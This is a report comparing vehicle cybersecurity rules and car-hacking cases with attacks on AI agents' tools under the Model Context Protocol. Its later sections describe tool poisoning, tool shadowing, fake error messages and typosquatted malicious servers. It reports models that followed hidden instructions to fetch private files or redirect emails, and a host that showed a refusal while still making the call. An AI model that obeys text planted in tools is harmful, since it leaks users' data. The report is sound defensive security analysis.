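# Lessons from vehicle cybersecurity regulation for securing the tools and plugins of AI agents

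## How cars and AI agents came to depend on outside services

A connected car has a mobile-network link that lets its manufacturer, and often other companies, read its data and send it commands. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions outside the model, such as reading mail or making a payment. One company puts its name on each product, but other companies write or run many of the parts that make it useful. An attacker who cannot break the product itself can try one of those parts instead.

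Carmakers faced the risks of depending on outside suppliers before developers of AI agents did. Since July 2022, European Union authorities have had to refuse approval for a new car model unless its maker shows that it manages cyber risk, including risk from suppliers. The protocol that many AI agents use to reach their tools dates only from November 2024 and has no approval step.

### A connected car

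A modern car contains a network of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), each of which runs one or more functions, such as braking or the door locks. A car can have up to 150 ECUs and about 100 million lines of code, according to a June 2020 press release from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules.

The units exchange messages over the CAN bus, a shared internal network that became an ISO standard in 1993. *Smart Car Privacy* (2025), a survey of attacks, describes it as the most popular network for this purpose. The basic CAN bus does not authenticate senders, so a door unit that receives an unlock message cannot check which unit sent it. Engineers could accept this while every unit on the bus came from the factory and none connected to the outside. Most cars also have a central gateway, an ECU that joins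 the separate internal networks and passes messages between them.

The telematics unit ended the car's isolation from outside networks. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) describes Tesla's unit as connected to the car's internal networks and, over the mobile network, to Tesla's servers. The Android Open Source Project's guide for carmakers, *Set up remote access*, is written for cars with a telematics unit that can receive messages from the cloud at any time.

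Back-end servers store vehicle data, deliver software updates and relay remote commands. Owners reach them through the manufacturer's phone app. These servers are a common weak point. In *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) confirmed 649 vulnerabilities, most of them from hacking competitions in China on 48 vehicles. They located 37.8 percent in the cloud platform, more than in any part of the car. Because contestants chose where to look, the figure is a better guide to what skilled outsiders find than to where all the flaws are.

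Owners also add aftermarket devices, such as trackers and diagnostic dongles, which often plug into the car's diagnostic port. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) notes that users can observe messages on the internal networks through this port and send messages that control the vehicle. The manufacturer did not choose these devices and may not know they are installed.

### From phone to door

Best Car Audio, a trade publication, describes the general route a command takes when an owner taps "unlock" in the manufacturer's app. Owners' documentation and a study of BMW cars show who makes the parts along that route, though the details here come from different car brands.

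The carmaker provides the app, and the owner relies on it to keep strangers from opening the car. Even here, a second company can be involved. Mopar, the parts and service brand of the carmaker Stellantis, says in its *Connected Services Remote Door Lock/Unlock FAQs* that activating remote services requires a username, password and PIN from SiriusXM Guardian, a connected-car service of the radio company SiriusXM. The vehicle also needs an active subscription to that service.

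The request goes to a back-end server that the carmaker or a contractor runs. The server authenticates the request and sends a new message to the vehicle. The later steps don't use the owner's password, so they depend on the server having matched the right person to the right car.

A mobile carrier delivers the message to the telematics unit. Cai, Wang and Zhang examined BMWs in 2017 and 2018 for *0-days & Mitigations*. The supplier Peiker Acustic made the telematics unit in those cars, with a Qualcomm modem processor and a Freescale chip for the CAN bus. BMW relied on the unit to accept only genuine messages from its servers and to turn them into messages for the internal network. The message then goes through the central gateway, which should pass on only what a telematics unit needs to send, to the control unit that works the lock. A confirmation returns by the same route. Mopar warns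 owners that a request can take three minutes or more to reach the vehicle.

According to Tesla's *Vehicle Commands*, the car itself also rejects any command that isn't signed with an application's virtual key, which the car must already hold.

Outside companies can also send commands to cars. Tesla's *Third-Party Tokens* describes how an owner approves a list of permissions and an outside app then receives an access token, a string of characters that Tesla's servers accept as proof of those permissions. One permission covers unlocking and remote start. Smartcar's *Vehicle commands* advertises a single interface that lets app developers lock and unlock cars from dozens of brands.

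### An AI agent

A language model on its own only produces text. If someone asks it to arrange a meeting, it cannot see their calendar and can only list the steps for them to carry out by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

The host application runs the agent, connects it to tools and holds its permissions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Desktop, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor as examples. The tools come from tool servers, which may be small programs on the user's computer or services that another company runs online.

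Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way for hosts to find and call tools. A developer can write a tool server once and offer it to every compatible host, which helps explain the protocol's growth. Huang and colleagues report that one marketplace listed more than 18,000 servers within about a year. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated software builds inflate such counts, but the protocol is plainly in wide use.

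The Model Context Protocol leaves most security work to the host. According to its *Architecture* (2026), the host opens a separate connection to each server, enforces security policies and handles user consent. The host also keeps the full conversation, so each server receives only the context it needs and cannot inspect other servers.

Access tokens do the same job in the Model Context Protocol as in Tesla's scheme. A server must accept only tokens meant for that server, under the protocol's authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anyone who steals a token can make requests that look legitimate, according to the same rules. Authorization as a whole was optional in the previous version of the protocol, from November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

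### Paying an invoice

Suppose an office manager types "pay this invoice" into a host application connected to a mail tool and a payment tool. The host's developer may be OpenAI, Anthropic or a much smaller firm. The manager relies on that developer to connect only approved servers and to use the permissions granted only for the requested task.

The host has already requested a list of tools from both servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs the tool expects. The server's developer wrote the description, and the host places it in the text the model reads. If the description is false, the model will usually have no other description to check it against.

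The model, which may come from a different company than the host, first calls the mail tool and gets back the text of the invoice. The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, wrote that text. It could carry a prompt injection, an attack in which text the model reads as data makes it act on an attacker's instructions. The model takes a payee, an account number and an amount from the invoice, then selects the payment tool and fills in the inputs.

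At this point the host can stop and show the manager the payment. MCP recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and hosts can design this step as they like. Some may decide based on a tool's labels. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers described a host that automatically approves tools labeled read-only if they come from a trusted server, and requires confirmation for tools labeled "destructive". Because the server's developer writes these labels, hosts must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. The manager is also an imperfect check. Huang and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people habitually approve requests without reading them.

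If the manager agrees, the host sends the call and the access token to the payment server. The server's operator may be a bank, a payment company, or an unrelated developer who has built a wrapper around a bank's interface. The operator is responsible for validating the inputs and enforcing the token's limits, and can also have the server pause the call to ask for further confirmation. The server then places the payment order, and the result goes back to the model, which reports it to the manager.

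Judging from the two designs, the important difference is in the messages sent. An unlock command comes from a short list that the carmaker defined, and it means the same thing at the lock as on the phone. The model composed the payment order as it ran, partly from words that a stranger wrote. The money can go to the wrong account even if the token is valid, the server is genuine and every later part works correctly. A signature of the kind Tesla uses would show which host sent the call, but not whether the manager meant to pay that payee.

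### The vehicle rules

UN R155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, a public authority's decision before sale that a vehicle design meets the rules. It also requires the manufacturer to run a cyber security management system (CSMS), a set of processes for finding, treating and monitoring cyber risk. UN R156 governs how manufacturers manage software updates to approved vehicles. Most manufacturers use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to build a CSMS, and the requirements of R155 map closely onto it, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU law on the security of products with digital elements, covers a wide range of other goods but excludes type-approved vehicles.

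Oberti, Abrate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* that R155 makes the vehicle manufacturer solely responsible for the security of its product, while the CRA extends responsibility for an incident to suppliers. The United States instead has non-binding federal best practices for vehicle cybersecurity.

Inside Global Tech, a law blog, reported the adoption of the two UN regulations. The European Union's Regulation 2019/2144 on vehicle safety set the dates on which R155 became compulsory.

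| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2020 | UNECE adopts R155 and R156 |
| January 2021 | Both regulations enter into force |
| 6 July 2022 | EU authorities must refuse approval to new vehicle types that do not comply with R155 |
| 7 July 2024 | EU authorities must refuse to register any new vehicle that does not comply with R155 |

Vehicles built in small series got two more years at each stage. Anthropic released MCP four months after the last date in the table.

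### Three questions for each rule

A rule that works for cars can fail for AI agents, either because agents lack the problem it addresses or because it relies on something that only the car industry has. Judging whether a rule would work for agents means identifying the vehicle problem it addresses, then checking whether agents have that problem and whether the things the rule relies on exist for agents: a stable product, an identified maker and an authority that can refuse approval. Little published work compares the two fields directly, so these judgments are inferences except where a named source supplies them.

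UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, needs a stable product because the authority approves a vehicle type rather than each car. It defines a type partly by the essential aspects of its electronic architecture and external interfaces, so one approval can cover every car that shares them. A tool server is less stable because MCP allows its list of tools to change over time. MCP recommends but does not require that servers that support change notices send one when the list changes.

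Car manufacturers are easy to identify. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under R155, and it must show that it manages the risks in its supply chain. The developer of a large host application is just as easy to identify, but the author of an MCP server on a marketplace may not be. MCP also does not guarantee that server names are unique.

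An EU authority must refuse to approve a vehicle type if, for example, the manufacturer skipped the required risk assessment. The manufacturer cannot sell the cars anyway, because nobody could register them. MCP has no equivalent authority. Host developers could block servers and marketplaces could decline to list them, but both have a commercial interest in offering more tools.

R155 requires every approved vehicle to carry an indelible mark near the manufacturer's data plate, with a letter E in a circle, the number of the approving country and the approval number. Without the mark, nobody could tell by looking at a car whether its type had passed. Similarly, an AI agent's tool descriptions don't show whether anyone has examined the server behind them. But a mark would be less reliable for a server, which could receive one and change its tools the next day, than for a car, whose architecture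 stays largely the same for life. A digital signature over a specific list of tools, renewed at every change, would come closer to serving the same purpose. Someone would still have to issue it, and on a remote server it would cover only the tool descriptions, not the code behind them.

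## How attackers reached cars through connected services

Researchers who wanted to take over a car in 2010 had to plug a laptop into its internal network. Later attacks went through the car's mobile connection, and then through the servers that send it commands. By late 2024, two researchers could unlock and start connected Subarus across the United States through a website meant for Subaru employees.

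### From the diagnostic port to the mobile network

Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* in 2010. They connected a laptop to the diagnostic port of an ordinary sedan and sent their own messages over its internal network. What Car? reported in *Hackers could soon target your car* that the researchers could turn off the brakes and make the instruments give false readings.

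The unauthenticated CAN bus was part of the problem, but some control units also did not follow standards that should have limited the damage. The standards required them to refuse certain diagnostic commands while the car was moving, but Koscher's team found units that carried out those commands with the wheels turning.

In 2011, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, showed that attackers could take control of a car's internal network without getting inside the car. It answered critics who had objected that anyone who can get inside a car can also cut its brake lines. The researchers broke in through a doctored music file on a CD, Bluetooth, the diagnostic equipment that mechanics use, and the telematics unit's mobile connection. The diagnostic equipment most resembled the dealer portals of later years, because one compromised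 device in a workshop could infect every car that came in for service.

The researchers did not name the manufacturer, which was General Motors. Black Duck, a software security company, notes that millions of GM cars and trucks remained vulnerable to a remote exploit for nearly five years.

In a widely publicized 2015 attack, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a highway. They got in through Uconnect, the car's entertainment system, which connected to Sprint's mobile network. A service inside Uconnect accepted commands without a password, and Sprint's network let outside devices reach it.

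Uconnect's main processor could not send messages on the CAN bus, but a second chip connected to it could. That chip installed new software without checking who had written it. After replacing the chip's software, Miller and Valasek could send messages to the control units. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025) reports that Miller and Valasek could disable the brakes, cut the engine and control the steering. Some of this worked only at low speed.

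Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software update, as Öz (2026) recounts in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*. The recall covered cars with the affected equipment, whether or not anyone had attacked them. The company could not send the update over the mobile network, so owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer. In the meantime, Sprint blocked the attack route on its network. Carmakers later fitted stronger gateways between entertainment systems and driving controls.

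The car's safety depended on which devices Sprint allowed to reach it, even though the carrier made none of the car's components and sent it no commands.

### Servers that took a vehicle number as proof

The 2022 attacks went through the servers that control cars' remote functions, not the software in the cars. In *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, security researcher Sam Curry traces them to a trip to Maryland that fall. He and some friends were experimenting with the app for a fleet of electric scooters when every scooter on the campus honked for 15 minutes. They realized that nearly every car made in the previous five years had similar remote functions, and spent the next few months testing the servers behind them.

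One of their targets was Sirius XM Connected Vehicle Services, a subsidiary of the satellite radio company. It runs remote services for carmakers and claimed on its website to serve more than 12 million vehicles in North America, according to SecurityWeek's *Several Car Brands Exposed to Hacking by Flaw in Sirius XM*. Its customers included Honda, Nissan, BMW, Hyundai, Toyota and Subaru. Owners of these cars might not have known that Sirius XM could unlock them.

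The service required only a vehicle identification number (VIN) to act on a car. Most cars display their VIN behind the windshield, so it is not secret. The server should have checked whether the requester had any right to that car. Security engineers call this check authorization, as distinct from authentication, which establishes who is making the request.

Curry reported that the group needed only a VIN to lock, unlock, start, stop and locate Honda, Acura, Nissan and Infiniti cars. They could also take over the owner's account, read the owner's name and address, and stop the owner from managing the car remotely.

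Sirius XM called the problem an authorization flaw in "a specific telematics program". In a statement carried by The Truth About Cars' *Hackers Use SiriusXM to Hack Into Several Automakers' Vehicles*, the company said that it fixed the flaw within 24 hours and that nobody had used it to compromise data or alter an account. The figure of 12 million vehicles therefore covers the whole service, and fewer vehicles may have been open to this flaw.

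Sirius XM's repair was much faster than Fiat Chrysler's because the company changed its own servers and owners didn't have to do anything. Controlling many cars from one place made both the attack and the fix quick.

Curry's group found other services with the same kind of power. Forrester's *Vehicle Security* puts the number of affected manufacturers at 16. The largest exposure was at Spireon, which sells aftermarket trackers and fleet management. An old website for Spireon's staff passed text from its login form to a database without making it safe first, and the group used this flaw to gain administrator access. They estimated that they could then have sent commands to 15.5 million vehicles, including commands to unlock the doors or disable the starter. They could also have replaced the software on the trackers. Some of the vehicles belonged to police and ambulance fleets.

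At Mercedes-Benz, the weak point was a sign-up page for independent repair shops. The page had to be public because any repair shop might need to request tools from the carmaker. It appeared to store new accounts in the same database as employee accounts, so a repair shop's login also worked on internal sites. Curry's group reached Mercedes's source code, its staff chat and systems that communicate with customers' cars. Mercedes's security team at first misunderstood how serious this was and asked for more proof. The researchers did not report sending a command to a Mercedes, so this case does not show that they could control the cars.

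BMW's login service for staff and dealers exposed the one-time codes meant to protect password resets. The group used one to enter a dealer's account, where they could look up a car's sales documents by VIN, and went no further.

### Portals for dealers and employees

Kia was also among the companies in the 2022 findings. It fixed those flaws, but in June 2024 Curry and three other researchers found another way in through its dealer website.

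When someone buys a Kia, the dealer uses the dealer portal to match the buyer's account with the new car's VIN, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of Kia vehicles were vulnerable to remote attacks* (2024). A dealer must therefore be able to set who counts as a car's owner. Hackaday (2024) reports that Curry was surprised to find that an outsider could register as a dealer. Kia's servers then let that outsider assign ownership.

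The researchers used another company's lookup service to turn a license plate into a VIN. Then they used their dealer access to find the owner's details and replace the owner's email address with their own. After that, Kia's system treated commands from the researchers as the owner's.

Curry reports in *Hacking Kia* that the whole attack took about 30 seconds. An attacker could also have become a second user of the car without the owner noticing. The attack worked even if the owner had no active subscription to Kia's connected services, because the equipment in the car still responded. A subscription check like the one Stellantis describes for its own remote services might have protected some owners without subscriptions, but only by luck, since its purpose is to collect payment.

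The researchers could locate and unlock every Kia they listed from model years 2022 to 2025, and start nearly all of them. On some models they could also see through the car's cameras. They could locate many of the 2018 cars but not unlock or start them, and they could not reach other 2018 cars at all. Some reports overstated how many cars were at risk. Malwarebytes, for example, wrote that the researchers could take over any Kia built after 2013.

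Kia took about two months to patch the flaw, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*. The company confirmed to the researchers that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously, and the researchers never released their demonstration tool.

On November 20, 2024, Curry and a colleague, Shubham Shah, found a flaw in the site Subaru employees used to administer Starlink, the company's connected-car service (unrelated to SpaceX's satellite network). They published it in January 2025. The site let visitors reset an employee's password without proving they were that employee. A second login check ran only in the visitor's browser, where the visitor could remove it.

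A Subaru employee account gave access to every vehicle and customer account in the United States, Canada and Japan, Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru*. An attacker could find a person by last name and ZIP code, email address, phone number or license plate, and then start, stop, lock, unlock or locate that person's car. The employee site also held a year of location history, accurate to within five meters, with a new entry each time the engine started.

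The broken password reset was a simple mistake, and Subaru fixed it within a day. The broad access given to ordinary staff accounts is harder to explain as a mistake. Call center staff may need to unlock a car for a stranded customer, but it is less clear why they would need to see where the customer had been for the past year. A dishonest employee could have looked up that history without exploiting any flaw.

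### Location data from 800,000 cars

In December 2024, news came out that data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas had been open to anyone on the internet for several months. The data included precise GPS positions and the owners' email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, according to *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026).

The cars had sent the data to a cloud service, and Hegyi and Erdődi identify Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, as the company responsible. In this case, no check limited who could read the stored data. The leak could show where a named person slept, worked or saw a doctor, but it did not let anyone unlock or start a car.

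A group of ethical hackers found the Volkswagen data leak after a tip from a whistleblower. Delaryd (2026), in *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare*, cites press reports that Volkswagen's side closed it before anyone misused the data. Data misuse is harder to rule out than car theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and whether the copying can be detected later depends on what the server recorded.

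Cariad belongs to Volkswagen, so the case shows that a carmaker can run a badly protected service itself, just as an outside supplier can.

### Devices in the diagnostic port

The diagnostic port that Koscher's team used in 2010 has also become a remote entry point, because owners plug wireless devices into it. In 2015, researchers at the University of California San Diego attacked a type of dongle that insurers and fleet operators used to monitor driving. According to Hegyi and Erdődi, the researchers controlled the windshield wipers and brakes of a 2013 Corvette by sending text messages to the dongle. General Motors built the car, but the dongle's maker decided which senders' commands the dongle would accept.

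Five years later, in 2020, Haohuang Wen, Qi Alfred Chen and Zhiqiang Lin presented the broadest study of these products, *Plug-N-Pwned*, at the USENIX Security conference. They bought all 77 wireless diagnostic dongles that Amazon sold in the United States in February 2019 and built a tool to test them automatically on a real car. The tests covered each stage of an attack, from connecting to the dongle to sending messages into the vehicle.

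Researchers found five types of vulnerability, four of them new, and every one of the 77 dongles they examined had at least two. Many dongles let any phone in wireless range connect, then passed its messages on to the car without checking whether a diagnostic app would ever need to send them. The researchers built working attacks that could leak private data, help a thief or endanger the driver.

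These numbers cover the dongles on sale in early 2019 and don't show how many were in use. An attacker also usually had to be near the car. Researchers have found serious flaws in individual products too, including Bosch's Drivelog dongle and a tracker from the Chinese company MiCODUS.

Curry could write to Kia and Subaru to report the flaws. Wen's team, however, could find no contact for the makers of 30 of the 77 dongles, as Medam (2026) notes in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*. For those products, the team instead filed entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.

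### What the counts of reported flaws show

Researchers chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases are poor evidence of where most weaknesses are. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology used public records to find out. Their study, *Mapping the landscape of software vulnerabilities in connected vehicles*, appeared in the *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026.

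Öz and colleagues collected automotive entries from the US National Vulnerability Database for January 2022 to September 2024 and checked them against other security sources. They sorted the remaining 413 vulnerabilities by the software affected, the severity and the stage of development at which the flaw arose. External applications, which include apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for 36.2 percent. Another 23.5 percent were in chips and embedded software, and 14.8 percent were in telematics. More flaws arose during coding than at any other stage, followed by design.

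*Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45 percent had a high severity rating. According to the university's announcement, the share in apps, websites and cloud services was nearly three times that of the earlier period, for which the researchers used a study covering 2010 to 2019.

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers helps explain the change. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, searched the same database for car-related terms, removed false matches by hand and assigned each remaining flaw to one part of the vehicle or the systems around it. They found 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024. Adding up their yearly counts, which fall three short of that total, gives these figures:

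| Where the flaw was | 2018–2021 | 2022–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| External applications | 64 | 168 |
| Chips and embedded software | 903 | 118 |
| Telematics | 51 | 64 |
| Everything else | 112 | 180 |
| All reported flaws | 1,130 | 530 |

External applications' share of reported flaws rose from about 6 percent to 32 percent. Much of that increase came from a sharp drop in reports of chip flaws, which were unusually numerous in 2019 because of a wave of reports about Qualcomm products. Excluding chip flaws, the share still rose clearly, from 28 percent to 41 percent.

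The type of flaw changed too. Reports of SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command, rose from 10 in the first period to 77 in the second. Spireon's login page had this flaw, which web developers have known how to prevent for decades. Basu said the team was surprised by how basic some of the weaknesses were, including passwords nobody had changed since installation.

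"External applications" is a broad category that, in the 2025 paper, includes software for charging, parking, car rental, dealerships and insurance. A flaw in a rental company's booking page could expose customers' addresses without giving anyone control of a car. The counts also depend on how flaws are sorted. The 2025 paper lists 530 flaws for a period in which the 2026 study lists 413.

None of these figures is a count of attacks. According to Öz, only 17 of the automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. That number may be too low, because the catalog can include only exploitation that someone noticed and reported.

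The database probably also misses many server flaws. It mainly covers products that customers install and have to patch, and a company that repairs its own website often has no reason to request an entry. The hacking competitions that Wang and colleagues studied avoid this problem because contestants attacked working systems. That sample has its own bias, but it also points to weaknesses outside the car itself.

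Basu's team also scanned 20 open-source projects that carmakers use in vehicles or to develop them, and found 827 libraries with known vulnerabilities. A library is ready-made code that many programs can share. A vulnerable library in a project doesn't mean that any car runs the affected code, and the 20 projects may not represent the industry.

### Genuine commands from the wrong people

In the Sirius XM, Kia and Subaru cases, a legitimate service passed on a command it should have rejected. The car received a genuine message from the right server over the normal mobile link and carried it out. Authentication on the CAN bus, the obvious remedy for what Koscher's team found, would not have stopped these attacks, because the telematics unit was allowed to send unlock messages and had received a valid request to send one.

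Only the server could have detected that a request was unauthorized. It had, or could have had, a record of which car belonged to which customer, and could have checked that record before sending anything. This check is simple for an owner's command but harder for dealers and employees, whose jobs involve other people's cars. A dealer portal could limit each dealer to cars it had just sold, and a support site could require the owner's agreement before showing a car's location. Unlike a better login page, such limits would also help against stolen passwords and dishonest staff.

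Another approach is to have the car decide whether to accept a command, as Tesla does with signed commands. An attacker who took over a server could not unlock a Tesla just by sending the usual message. That protection would fail if the same server could also add new keys, roughly as Kia's dealer portal could add new owners. Signed commands also would not protect location history already stored elsewhere.

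These cases are poor evidence of whether UN R155 works. The Sirius XM service and the Kia models on the researchers' list were North American, and neither the United States nor Canada requires approval of a car's cybersecurity before sale. However, as Medam points out, R155 lists back-end servers among the sources of threats to a vehicle. A manufacturer seeking approval in Europe is therefore responsible, at least formally, for addressing threats from a dealer website.

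## How attackers reach AI agents through tools and plugins

Kia's servers sent unlock commands for people who were not authorized to access the car. Attackers can misuse an AI agent in much the same way, because the agent acts with its user's credentials. They can publish a malicious tool, take over a legitimate one, plant text where a legitimate tool will retrieve it, or exploit a tool that has more permissions than its task requires.

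### One tool call, step by step

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) followed tool calls through four host applications: Claude Desktop and the coding programs Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. They compared the model's logged output with what the host then did.

The user first finds an email server in a public registry and adds it to the host's settings. If the server runs locally, the host starts it as a program on the user's computer, usually with the user's access to files. An attacker who controls the listing can therefore get code onto the computer before the agent calls any tools. A remote server gives the attacker less at this stage, only a place in the host's list of tools, but the attacker later receives whatever data the agent sends to the server.

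The host collects the tool descriptions from every connected server and sends them to the model, along with its own standing instructions and the conversation so far. The model reads all of them before it picks a tool, so whoever writes one description can influence the use of every other tool. In one of Li and Gao's tests, a tool for adding two numbers had a note about emails in its description. When the user asked the model to send an email, the model replaced the recipient with the attacker's address, even though the adding tool never ran. Li and Gao call this tool shadowing, and it worked in most of the settings they tried in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline.

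Next, the model returns a tool's name and inputs. An attacker who controls this choice can repurpose any connected tool, and the hosts did little to prevent that. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked a suspicious call, but at other times it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. The other three ran the call without checking its inputs. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, even if the model had picked the other, so an attacker's tool could receive calls meant for another. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behavior but classed it as a functional issue.

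The host then sends the call. The email server usually holds a token or password for the user's mailbox, so an attacker who controls the server can read the message and do anything else those credentials allow. Some servers increase the damage by forwarding the user's token to another service. Kraishan (2026) calls this token passthrough in *Same Name, Different Server* and notes that the other service's records will show the server's actions as the user's.

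Finally, the tool returns its result as text, which the model reads before deciding what to do next. Li and Gao built a tool that failed on purpose and returned an error message about a missing input. The models often fetched the missing data, which could be a private file. These false error messages generally worked more often than false descriptions. They are also harder to catch, because a user who inspects the tool's description will find nothing wrong.

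All four hosts ask the user to confirm each call unless the user has turned on automatic running. This gives the user a chance to stop an attack, but three of the hosts collapse the call's details by default. In the tool-shadowing test, the user could see only that the email had been sent, not where it went.

### Malicious tools

In a tool poisoning attack, the attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Li and Gao tested a poisoned tool that required a private file before it would add two numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fetched the file in all five runs on every host tested, while GPT-4o did so in one to four of the five runs, depending on the host. Gemini sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but still followed them. Five runs are enough to show that an attack is possible but too few to give a reliable success rate.

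Huang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in November 2025, with seven host applications and four poisoned tools. The tools were designed to make the agent hand over credential files, log the user's other tool calls, show a link with a disguised destination, and download and run a script.

| Host application | Credential files | Logging | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
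| Claude Desktop | Stopped | Partial | Stopped | Stopped |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeded |
| Continue | Stopped | Stopped | Partial | Stopped |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Claude Code | Partial | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Stopped | Partial |

Cursor failed every test. Only one attack fully succeeded against the other six hosts, when Cline ran the script. That result is weaker than it looks because the tester had explicitly told Cline to run it, and Cursor's last failure also followed an explicit instruction. Gemini CLI and Claude Code stopped the disguised link only because they run in a text terminal, where a link cannot hide its destination.

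The programs in the table were also not all tested with the same model settings. Cursor ran with its default choice of models, while Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of Cursor's failures may therefore be due to a model rather than to Cursor itself.

Much of the protection came from the models. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only in part. Several attacks failed because Claude refused to carry them out. In Li and Gao's earlier tests, Claude Desktop with Sonnet 4 handed over the private file every time. A few months later, with Sonnet 4.5, it refused a similar request. The tests were not identical, but the change suggests that the newer model resists this attack better. A user who switches to another model could lose that protection even if the host stays the same. These results apply only to the versions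 tested, all of which are now more than a year old.

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use stole users' emails without trying to influence a model. The package, called postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to the security company Koi, which found it, a developer copied Postmark's open-source server and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as advertised. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the next version, 1.0.16, came out on September 17, 2025. It added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address.

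Users trusted a familiar name and a good record, and the package changed after they had installed it. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm, which left the name free for someone else to use. The theft was in the code, so checking the tool description would not have revealed it. A more cautious model would not have helped either, because its input showed only emails going out as requested.

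It is unclear how many people had emails stolen. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth of them were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organizations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were taken. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,643 downloads in total. Koi sells a product that screens such packages, so it had some reason to favor a larger estimate. OSV's public malware record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the malicious version nine days after its release. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but that did not remove it from computers that already had it.

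Copying the name of a legitimate package is still an easy way for attackers to reach AI agents. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an npm package that took the plain name of the official server for the Postgres database. As soon as anyone installed it, it ran code that sent out the computer's name. Li and Gao had already found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6 percent of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these packages are probably innocent, but a user cannot tell from the name which one is the original.

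OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, had the same problem with its plugins, which it calls skills. In early 2026, security researchers found hundreds of malicious skills in its marketplace, ClawHub. Many listed another program that users supposedly had to install first, and that program stole passwords. The attackers mostly deceived users, who trusted the marketplace listings, and had little need to deceive the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, uses OpenClaw as a case study in real security failures.

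### Honest tools in the wrong hands

An attacker who takes over an existing tool inherits its users and reputation. Li and Gao looked for servers vulnerable to such a takeover. Four of the registries they studied list only a server's name and a link to its code, which is nearly always hosted on GitHub. When a developer deletes a GitHub account, the name becomes available again after 90 days, but the registry may still list the old link. Li and Gao found 212 listings that linked to deleted accounts whose names anyone could register. Another 304 linked to accounts that had since changed names, leaving the old names free.

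Together these make up about 1 percent of the listings in the four indexes. Li and Gao did not register any of the names and do not report that attackers had. The risk arises because the registries check a link only once, if at all. A similar risk arises when a carmaker's server keeps treating a car's previous owner as the current one.

A few developers made a takeover even easier by pasting their own GitHub tokens into the sample settings they posted for their servers on the registry mcp.so. Li and Gao found nine such tokens among 5,659 sets of settings. Five still worked in July 2025, and an attacker could have used them to rewrite the developers' public code. The registry did not reply to Li and Gao's report, but the working tokens later disappeared from the site.

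In August 2025, attackers did far more damage with tokens stolen from Drift, a website chat assistant from the sales software company Salesloft. The tokens gave Drift access to its business customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. The attackers used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Google's threat researchers reported that month that the attackers then searched the copied records for passwords and cloud access keys.

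Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were genuine, much as a Honda accepted messages from Sirius XM. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the attackers' access by revoking Drift's tokens. Drift is an AI product, but its language model played no part in the theft, and any service that stored the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attackers.

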